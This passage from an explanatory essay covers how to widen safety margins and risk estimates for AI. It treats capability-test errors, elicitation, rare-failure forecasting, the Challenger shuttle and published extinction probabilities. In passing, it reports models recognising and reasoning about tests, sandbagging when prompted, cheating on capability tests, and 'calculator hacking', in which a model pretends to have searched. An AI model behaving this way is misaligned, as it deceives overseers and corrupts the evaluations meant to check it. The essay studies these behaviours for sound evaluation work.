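|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.13% | 2.3 standard errors (8 points) |
| Student-t, ν = 10 | 0.7% | 2.8 standard errors (9 points) |
| Student-t, ν = 2 | 4.8% | 7.0 standard errors (23 points) |

The six leading national laboratories achieved a ν of 10 on physical standards, while a ν of 2 is typical of nuclear physics. Capability tests have no comparable record for estimating ν, so a developer who uses the 8-point margin assumes a reliability that few fields of measurement have reached.

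Adding tasks makes the margin look safer than it is. With a hundred times as many tasks, the standard error falls to 0.33 points and the same 10-point gap becomes 30 standard errors. Even with ν = 2, the calculated chance of being above the limit is then only 0.06%. But the largest errors in capability tests don't shrink with the number of tasks, so the developer has to allow for them separately, in points rather than standard errors.

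### Why the errors lean one way

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, more tools, more computing power or further training. A test with weak elicitation gives a score below what the model can do, and *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, presents careful elicitation as a way to avoid this. Users and attackers can keep improving their methods long after the test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites a case in which tools and step-by-step reasoning, among other techniques, raised scores on a computer-security benchmark by up to 20 times. It also describes how much elicitation is enough as an open question.

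The gap can be large on an ordinary benchmark too. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in a simple harness, while the best public harness for the same model reached 62.2%, a difference of about 14 standard errors. Some of this gain may not carry over to other tasks, because the best harnesses often include knowledge specific to the benchmark.

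McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the gap more systematically. They gave models far more tokens than published tests usually allow, condensed long conversations so that the models could keep working, and let them submit answers repeatedly. Raising the budget from the usual level to the largest added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 11.7 on FrontierMath, but only 1.3 on TerminalBench, a test of command-line work, and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro. The usual budgets for the last two were already large. HealthBench, a medical test with a small usual budget, also gained only 0.3, so testing with a small budget doesn't always underestimate ability.

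These gains count a task as solved if any submission was correct. That suits an attacker who can see whether an attack worked, but it exaggerates what someone could do if they had to pick the right answer unaided. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 when it didn't. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks.

The next table shows what would happen to a safety margin if the model that scored 40% gained as much as models did on one of these benchmarks. The calculation uses the normal curve, with the ± that McFadyen and colleagues report for each gain taken as one standard deviation between models and added in quadrature to the 3.3 points.

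| Benchmark supplying the gain | Gain, in points | Expected score | Chance of being above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.0% | 0.13% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 40.3% | 0.2% |
| TerminalBench | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 41.3% | 0.6% |
| FrontierMath | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 51.7% | 56% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 51.9% | 57% |

The choice of benchmark matters far more here than the choice of error curve. A developer can avoid guessing by raising the token budget until the score stops rising, then applying the margin to the highest score, but sometimes the score keeps rising. On 71 computer-security challenges, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt, so even those scores were lower limits. Newer models also tended to reach higher scores at large budgets, so a gap measured on last year's model may be too small for this year's.

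Further training can make a model more capable than its safety test showed. AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on simulated company networks. The newer one completed an attack on a network called Cooling Tower, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer who tests one checkpoint and releases a later one therefore needs to widen the capability estimate to allow for the training in between.

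Models may also recognise tests and behave differently in them. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked which came from tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. A model that recognises a test when asked may not act on it, but GPT-5.2 also reasoned explicitly about being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment-test samples, depending on the group of tests, and in only 0.018% of real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

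Models may also underperform deliberately. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports AISI's finding that models can sometimes do this when a prompt tells them to. The finding doesn't show that they do it unprompted, and it gives no figure for how far to widen an estimate.

Capability tests can also overestimate a model's ability if it cheats or has memorised the answers. AISI found cheating in all of its computer-security capability tests. The tendency to underestimate also seems specific to capability. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) describes a study of six leading models in which the harness had little effect on measured safety when the test format stayed the same. Still, the cause of underestimated capability scores is known and usually still present, so a developer has good reason to shift the estimate upwards as well as widen it.

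### No failures in n trials

If a tester sees no harmful behaviour in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the rate p at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no failures, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This gives a limit of about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. After 1,000 trials with no failures, the limit is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million conversations. Lowering it to one in 10 million would take about 30 million trials with no failures.

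When some trials fail, *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies automated control policies, uses the exact version of the same limit. For k failures in n trials, this is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur with 5% probability. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

The rule assumes a single test, planned in advance. Testers who compare many candidate rules and keep one that passes need more examples. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, certifying an error rate below 5% takes 59 error-free examples for a single candidate rule, but 171 when the tester chooses from 315. Stopping a test when the results look good creates a similar problem.

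A low upper limit on the rate of known failures also does not account for new kinds of failure. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next session will show a new type of failure by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 12 types of failure each occurred exactly once in 10,000 sessions, the estimate is 0.12%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often the developer checks it and whenever testing stops.

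### When tests do not resemble use

The rule of three's most serious weakness is that its limit applies only to trials like those in the test. Suppose a model misbehaves only in conversations on one subject, which makes up 10% of real use, and does so in 1% of them. The real rate is 0.1%. If the test leaves out that subject, 10,000 trials will produce no failures and an upper limit of 0.03%, less than a third of the real rate. Running 100,000 trials lowers the limit to 0.003%, even further below the real rate. Li and colleagues extend their method to tests drawn from a different mix of tasks, but the developer has to know how the mixes differ.

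To make the test resemble real use, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. They predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 before looking at its record in real use. Across these and 40 retrospective predictions for two earlier models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4 the method did no better on average than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It helped mainly in the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating that assumption in 8 of them.

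The worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The prediction was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the result was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Sampling error alone is a poor explanation, because even if the prediction had rested on just two cases in 100,000 conversations, the exact upper limit would have been 6.3. Williams and colleagues trace the miss mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

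This record can give a widening factor. A new category's ratio of actual to predicted rate has a 20 in 21 chance, or about 95%, of falling below the largest of the 20 earlier ratios, by the same ranking argument used for past forecast errors. That largest ratio was 21, so the 95% upper limit for a similar prediction is 21 times the predicted rate. For a forecast of 5 cases per 100,000, the limit would be 105. The 95% is less certain because all 20 categories share one model and one simulation. OpenAI has since changed the part of the simulation it suspects was at fault, so later forecasts may need less widening, but it would have to compare some of them with actual rates to find out.

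### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from tests in which none occurs. They use the fact that a query which seems harmless may still produce a harmful answer once in thousands of attempts. Their method has four steps:

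1. Estimate, for each test query, the probability p that the model's answer shows the behaviour.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries with a higher score.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to predict the most dangerous query among n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert this back to a probability.

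Suppose that one query in 100 has a probability p of producing the behaviour above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p above one in 10,000. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. A straight-line extrapolation shrinks it by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should then produce the behaviour about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

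Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with automatically written requests for harmful chemical and biological information. They compared each forecast with a much larger set of held-out queries and with a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the test queries. The table gives typical errors, converted from the average errors in powers of ten.

| Quantity | Error of the ten-query method | Error of the log-normal method |
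|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold, from 1,000 test queries | Factor of 6 | Factor of 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

For the worst query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the result. If that figure and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of at least about 3,000. A developer who looked only at the 72% would underestimate how badly the method can fail. The errors were more often on the safe side, though, with forecasts too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

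The method did better with more test queries, and it needs enough of them to reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight. It also needs later queries to come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues didn't test a change of source, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. They compared forecasts with outcomes at up to about a thousand times the size of the test, well short of the billions of queries that popular models receive. They gave no intervals with their forecasts, so nobody can measure coverage.

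Another approach is to make the rare behaviour more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from an altered, less safe version of the model, then weights each harmful output by how likely the original model was to produce it. For a given query, 500 samples are enough to estimate a rate near one in 10,000, whereas 500 trials of the original model without a harmful output would only put an upper limit of 0.6% on the rate. The estimate can still miss harmful outputs that the altered model rarely produces, and it doesn't cover queries that nobody has tried.

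### The shuttle's one in 100,000

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at one in 100,000 flights, which Perlmutter, Campbell and MacCoun (2024) call the agency's official prediction. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the inquiry into the 1986 Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman contrasted this with the working engineers' estimates of around one in 100. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had flown 135 missions and lost two shuttles. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million under the managers' estimate and 39% under the engineers'.

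Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 12% on the chance of a loss per flight. Lowering that limit to the managers' figure of one in 100,000 would have taken 300,000 flights without a loss, or more than 800 years of daily launches.

NASA's range safety officer had compiled a better reference set, with 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of one in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below one in 100. The managers dismissed this record because those rockets had carried no crew. They widened their estimate less because of their own reputation for care. A developer makes the same mistake when it assumes that its tests are more reliable than everyone else's.

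Feynman also objected to how NASA used the term "safety factor". Hot gas had eroded rubber seals in the booster joints to a third of the depth at which a seal failed in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. The designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so the erosion was evidence that nobody fully understood the joint. NASA's curve for predicting erosion fitted the data only to within a factor of two. The same reasoning applies when a model gets partway through a dangerous task that its safeguards should have stopped at the start. The safeguards have already failed to work as designed, so the part of the task the model didn't complete isn't a safety margin.

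### What the rules say about margins

Feynman found that NASA's standards had also slipped over time. Engineers had originally certified an engine part for half the time that two samples had run successfully, but for some turbine blades they later allowed the full time at which the first cracks had appeared. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) guards against some of this slippage by having developers define their risk limits in advance. But developers still choose the level of risk they will accept, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out.

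Developers who sign the Code must apply those limits with a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin has to allow for capability gains after the assessment, weak elicitation, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" and the possible failure of safeguards. Before release, developers must send the EU's AI Office a report describing the margin and foreseeable conditions under which their case for safety would no longer hold. The Code sets no number for the margin. It also lets developers express the risk in words such as "moderate", which provide no number to measure a margin against.

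Developers' wording about safety margins has been similarly loose. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies and identifies capability thresholds as a common element. Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model without stronger safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for risk reports and external review. Google DeepMind (2025) applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical capability level, and in April 2026 it added a further set of levels to track. Neither "sufficiently far away" nor "before" specifies the margin in points or standard errors.

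The Code's reference to historical accuracy gives developers a reason to supply the numbers themselves. For a rare behaviour, a developer could publish the predicted rate, the widening factor and the past predictions used to set that factor. OpenAI could already do this with its 20 scored categories. For a capability limit, a developer could report the score at the largest budget, whether the score was still rising, the points added for later elicitation and the value of ν used to set the margin.

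## Widening estimates of catastrophe

A developer can eventually compare a predicted rate of misbehaviour with the rate in real use, but nobody can check the probability that AI will destroy humanity this way, because no such catastrophe has happened. Readers can judge how far to trust these probabilities only indirectly, from how accurate other kinds of estimate have been.

### The published estimates

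The 2022 tournament that produced forecasts of benchmark scores also covered human extinction. According to Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 people worked on their forecasts from June to October, with incentives for accuracy and for reasoning that improved other people's forecasts. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI specialists' was 3%. The superforecasters' median for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity was 2.13%.

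*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the AI Impacts surveys of researchers. The 2023 survey asked about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in three wordings, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. The newest large set of forecasts is in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), for which the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to assume either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. The institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk and published their views in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

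| Who answered | Event | Group's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Specialists in existential risk, 2022 | The same | 4.75% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% or 10% |
| Sceptical group in the adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
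| Concerned group in the adversarial collaboration | The same | 20% |
| Expert panel, 2026, assuming slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, assuming rapid progress | The same | 10% |

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists much higher figures from three individuals. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown. These statements are hand-picked and concern different events, so averaging them would be meaningless.

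The answer also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard, using a question very close to one of the AI Impacts questions. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. People who attend an event about extinction are probably more worried than most, and the Harvard survey was also conducted more than two years later.

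Estimates also depend on how the question is put. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which different wordings changed lay people's estimates of existential risk from AI by a factor of nearly a million. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other unlikely events. In Grace and colleagues' own survey, 51% of one group gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment through loss of control of AI, while 47% of a different group gave at least 10% to the same outcome from AI advances of any kind. The first event is a special case of the second, so its probability can't be higher, but the gap is only about 1.7 standard errors and may be due to chance. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey's framing more broadly.

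### What disagreement leaves out

Treating the spread of these estimates as the uncertainty is a mistake, and using the confidence interval around a group's median gives the narrowest range. The superforecasters' median is 0.38%, with an interval of 0.10% to 0.75%. This interval was calculated by resampling the forecasters, so it shows how much the median might move with a different sample of superforecasters. With 10,000 of them, the interval would shrink almost to nothing, but the group could still be wrong.

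The spread of individual answers is much wider. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) calculates that the middle 90% of the AI researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. This range leaves out each person's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) separated disagreement between experts from the experts' own uncertainty, for questions on which panel members could state it. Disagreement made up 51% of the total variation and the experts' own uncertainty made up 49%. To include both, the standard deviation of the experts' best guesses must therefore be multiplied by 1/√0.51 ≈ 1.4. Those questions covered topics such as electricity use and working hours, so the factor may differ for catastrophe.

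Neither part includes errors that everyone shares. Kauk's main experiment shows that close agreement can be weak evidence. Kauk asked 241 language models one of the AI Impacts questions. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers varied far less than the researchers' did, but Kauk thinks they probably repeat published surveys and other human writing. If the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.5, the 241 answers together carry about as much information as two independent judgements.

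Past accuracy doesn't settle which group to believe either. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall on 38 shorter-term questions from the 2022 tournament.

Waiting will do little to settle which group is right. If the concerned group's 20% and the sceptical group's 0.12% are each spread evenly over the years to 2100, ten years without a catastrophe would shift the odds in the sceptics' favour by only 3%.

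### The chance that the argument is wrong

Some stated risks are smaller than the chance that the reasoning behind them is wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which a physicist gave a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a disastrous black hole. The chance of a mistake in the underlying physics is far greater.

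Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this point into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument for the estimate is sound. A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a million, its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 1% if it were wrong. Then

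P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000011

or about 11 in a million. Ten of those 11 come from the second term. If the report had calculated one in a billion instead, the answer would still be 10 in a million, so a thousandfold improvement in the calculated risk would have bought almost nothing.

Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall. Similarly, doubt lowers estimates close to one because they have almost no room to rise. Ord and colleagues also argue that their formula doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. They reason that with no plausible mechanism for catastrophe, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel.

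The formula has less effect on most AI estimates, which are far above one in a million. With the same one-in-a-thousand chance of error, a 10% estimate can move by at most a tenth of a percentage point. *Pascal's mugging* is the objection that if tiny probabilities of enormous losses count, people could be obliged to act on almost any claim of disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) rejects this objection for AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny.

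Arguments about future AI are surely wrong more often than once in 1,000. Suppose a sceptic's argument puts the risk at 0.1%, but has a 20% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is 5%. The total risk is then 0.08% + 1% = 1.08%, more than ten times the original figure. A pessimist whose argument gives 90%, with the same 20% chance of error and 5% risk if wrong, should lower the estimate to 73%.

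### Where the two extra numbers could come from

Retraction rates give a starting point for P(not A). Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The rate of serious flaws is higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted. In particle physics, 2.4% of the compared pairs of results differ by more than five combined standard errors. At least one result in each of those pairs is probably badly wrong, which suggests a similar rate of about 1% of results.

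An auditor can also break the argument into parts. Ord and colleagues separate the background theory (T), the model that applies it to the case (M) and the calculation (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

An argument with three parts, each 99% reliable, has a 3% chance of failing. One safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), an American accelerator, used about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of failing.

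That argument did have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived similar natural collisions, but people can only observe a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this when the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected limit was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. A flaw in an argument for safety is therefore not in itself evidence of danger, and P(X|not A) may be very small.

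The second number, P(X|not A), is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues say few people would claim to know it, so they worked backwards from an acceptable level of risk. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and a disaster would kill the 6.5 billion people then alive, P(X|not A) × P(not A) must be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no argument that justified a figure that low.

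A forecaster can do better by asking what probability would have seemed reasonable before the argument was made, or by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. The collider's later safety report used the second approach. Its arguments were that black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each fail once in a thousand cases, both fail together only once in a million. But real arguments often share assumptions, just as repeated measurements share equipment, so the gain is usually smaller.

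### Widening a probability

Many forecasters would give a range as well as a single probability. A range of 0.2% to 5%, for example, could describe where the forecaster's estimate might end up after much more study. Doubling the width of that range in percentage points would push its lower end below zero, so the widening is better done on the log-odds scale:

x = ln(p/(1 − p))

On the log-odds scale, 1% is −4.60 and 50% is 0. A normal curve centred on −4.60 with a standard deviation of 1 has a 90% range that extends 1.645 to each side, or from about 0.2% to 5%. If past overconfidence suggests doubling the standard deviation, the range extends 3.29 to each side, or from about 0.04% to 21%.

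The median is still 1%, but the mean rises from 1.6% to 4.4%. The mean is the figure to use for a decision. For example, someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should act as if it were about 5%. The table shows the same doubling for other starting points.

| Median | 90% range before | Mean before | 90% range after | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% to 5% | 1.6% | 0.04% to 21% | 4.4% |
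| 10% | 2% to 37% | 13% | 0.4% to 75% | 20% |
| 50% | 16% to 84% | 50% | 4% to 96% | 50% |
| 90% | 63% to 98% | 87% | 25% to 99.6% | 80% |

Widening a low estimate raises its mean because the true figure can be much further above the estimate than below it. An estimate of 1% can be at most one percentage point too high, but it could be tens of points too low. Widening an estimate above 50% lowers its mean, because the true figure can then be further below the estimate than above it. An auditor who widens every estimate by the same factor therefore raises the sceptics' figures and lowers the pessimists'.

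The doubled range around 1% also contains the estimates from both sides of the adversarial collaboration, 0.12% and 20%, while the original range contains neither. This doesn't justify the factor of two, because the organisers chose the participants because they disagreed.

All of this assumes that the forecaster's 1% was a median. If the forecaster had already averaged over all their doubts, the 1% was a mean, and widening the range around it shouldn't change it. Keeping the mean at 1.6% while doubling the spread would lower the median from 1% to about 0.3%. An auditor has to ask whether a forecaster meant the median or the mean, which people who run surveys rarely do.

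### Does the record from physics apply?

The case for widening is that people who forecast human extinction are unlikely to be well calibrated. Researchers have found overconfidence in nearly every field they examined, and some of these forecasters were badly surprised by AI progress on benchmarks. Nobody can check their extinction forecasts, so they also get none of the rapid feedback that weather forecasters do.

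However, widening a personal probability can count the same doubt twice. A personal probability is supposed to include every doubt the person has, whereas a physicist's error bar can leave out an unknown fault in the apparatus. The sceptic who arrived at 1.08% had already allowed for a 20% chance that the argument was wrong. If an auditor makes the same allowance again, the estimate rises to 0.8 × 1.08% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.9%.

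A correction derived from ordinary questions can also fail badly for rare events. Statements that the officials from NATO countries rated 90% likely were true a little under 60% of the time. Shrinking the log-odds of a 1% probability by the same proportion raises it to about a third, which would be absurd as a general rule for accident risks. Overconfident estimates of rare events should move towards the usual frequency of such events, but nobody knows that frequency for AI catastrophe.

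Fast progress in capabilities also does not imply that the risk is high. The 2026 panel's median forecast for a catastrophe by 2100 was 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress, so a panel member who held those views and became certain of rapid progress would move only to 10%. The rest of the disagreement is about what very capable systems would do and how people would respond. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some panel members expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Hadshar reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament more than quadrupled their extinction forecasts when they assumed human-level or similarly transformative AI by 2070. A fourfold rise from 0.38% gives only 1.5%, half the AI specialists' figure.

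On balance, the record supports asking forecasters for ranges and showing what happens when those ranges are widened, but it doesn't show how much to widen them. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance of catastrophe without a range, it would be arbitrary to multiply that figure by a number from particle physics or to treat it as exact.

Ord and colleagues recommend checking a risk estimate against any smaller, more common disasters that the same reasoning predicts. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. If such an event happened, the experts thought there was a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031, when people can check whether it happened. One outcome would provide little evidence about the experts' calibration,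 but a few dozen such questions would provide some. Even then, skill at forecasting accidents may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

### Heavy tails and expected loss

So far the size of the loss has been fixed. If it is also uncertain, the worst cases can dominate the calculation. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that uncertainty about the basic structure of a problem makes the tail of the distribution heavier, and that learning doesn't remove this effect if the data can't narrowly limit the possible damage. The economic consequences of this uncertainty can then outweigh the effects of discounting, which gives less weight to losses in the distant future.

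A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose the chance that a disaster's severity exceeds x is 1/x², for x above 1. The loss is x³, up to a severity M at which nothing is left to lose. The expected loss is

2(M − 1) + M = 3M − 2

This comes to 28 if M is 10, 298 if M is 100, and 2,998 if M is 1,000. The answer depends almost entirely on how large the losses can get, which is the part of the problem people know least about. With a normal tail, the same change in M would make practically no difference, because severities above 10 would almost never occur.

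The economist Nordhaus pointed out that an infinite expected loss requires unlimited exposure as well as a heavy tail. In the example, any finite M gives a finite expected loss. Weitzman had concluded that a cost-benefit estimate in such cases "might conceivably be arbitrarily inaccurate". Devanney quotes this conclusion in *Where Marty Weitzman Went Wrong* and thinks it goes too far. The example is consistent with both Nordhaus's and Weitzman's positions, because the expected loss can be calculated for any chosen M, but the result is only as good as the reason for choosing that M.

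The probability of a single event such as extinction can't exceed 1, which limits the effect of a heavy tail in the forecaster's range. If the 90% range stays at 0.2% to 5% but the curve on the log-odds scale is a Student-t with ν = 2 instead of a normal curve, the mean probability rises from 1.6% to about 2.3%, a smaller increase than doubling the spread produced. The value of what would be lost has no such fixed limit. If only people now alive count, the loss is at most about 8 billion deaths. Ord and colleagues suggest that the loss of all future generations may be greater than that, and anyone who agrees has to choose a much larger M, with little evidence to guide the choice.
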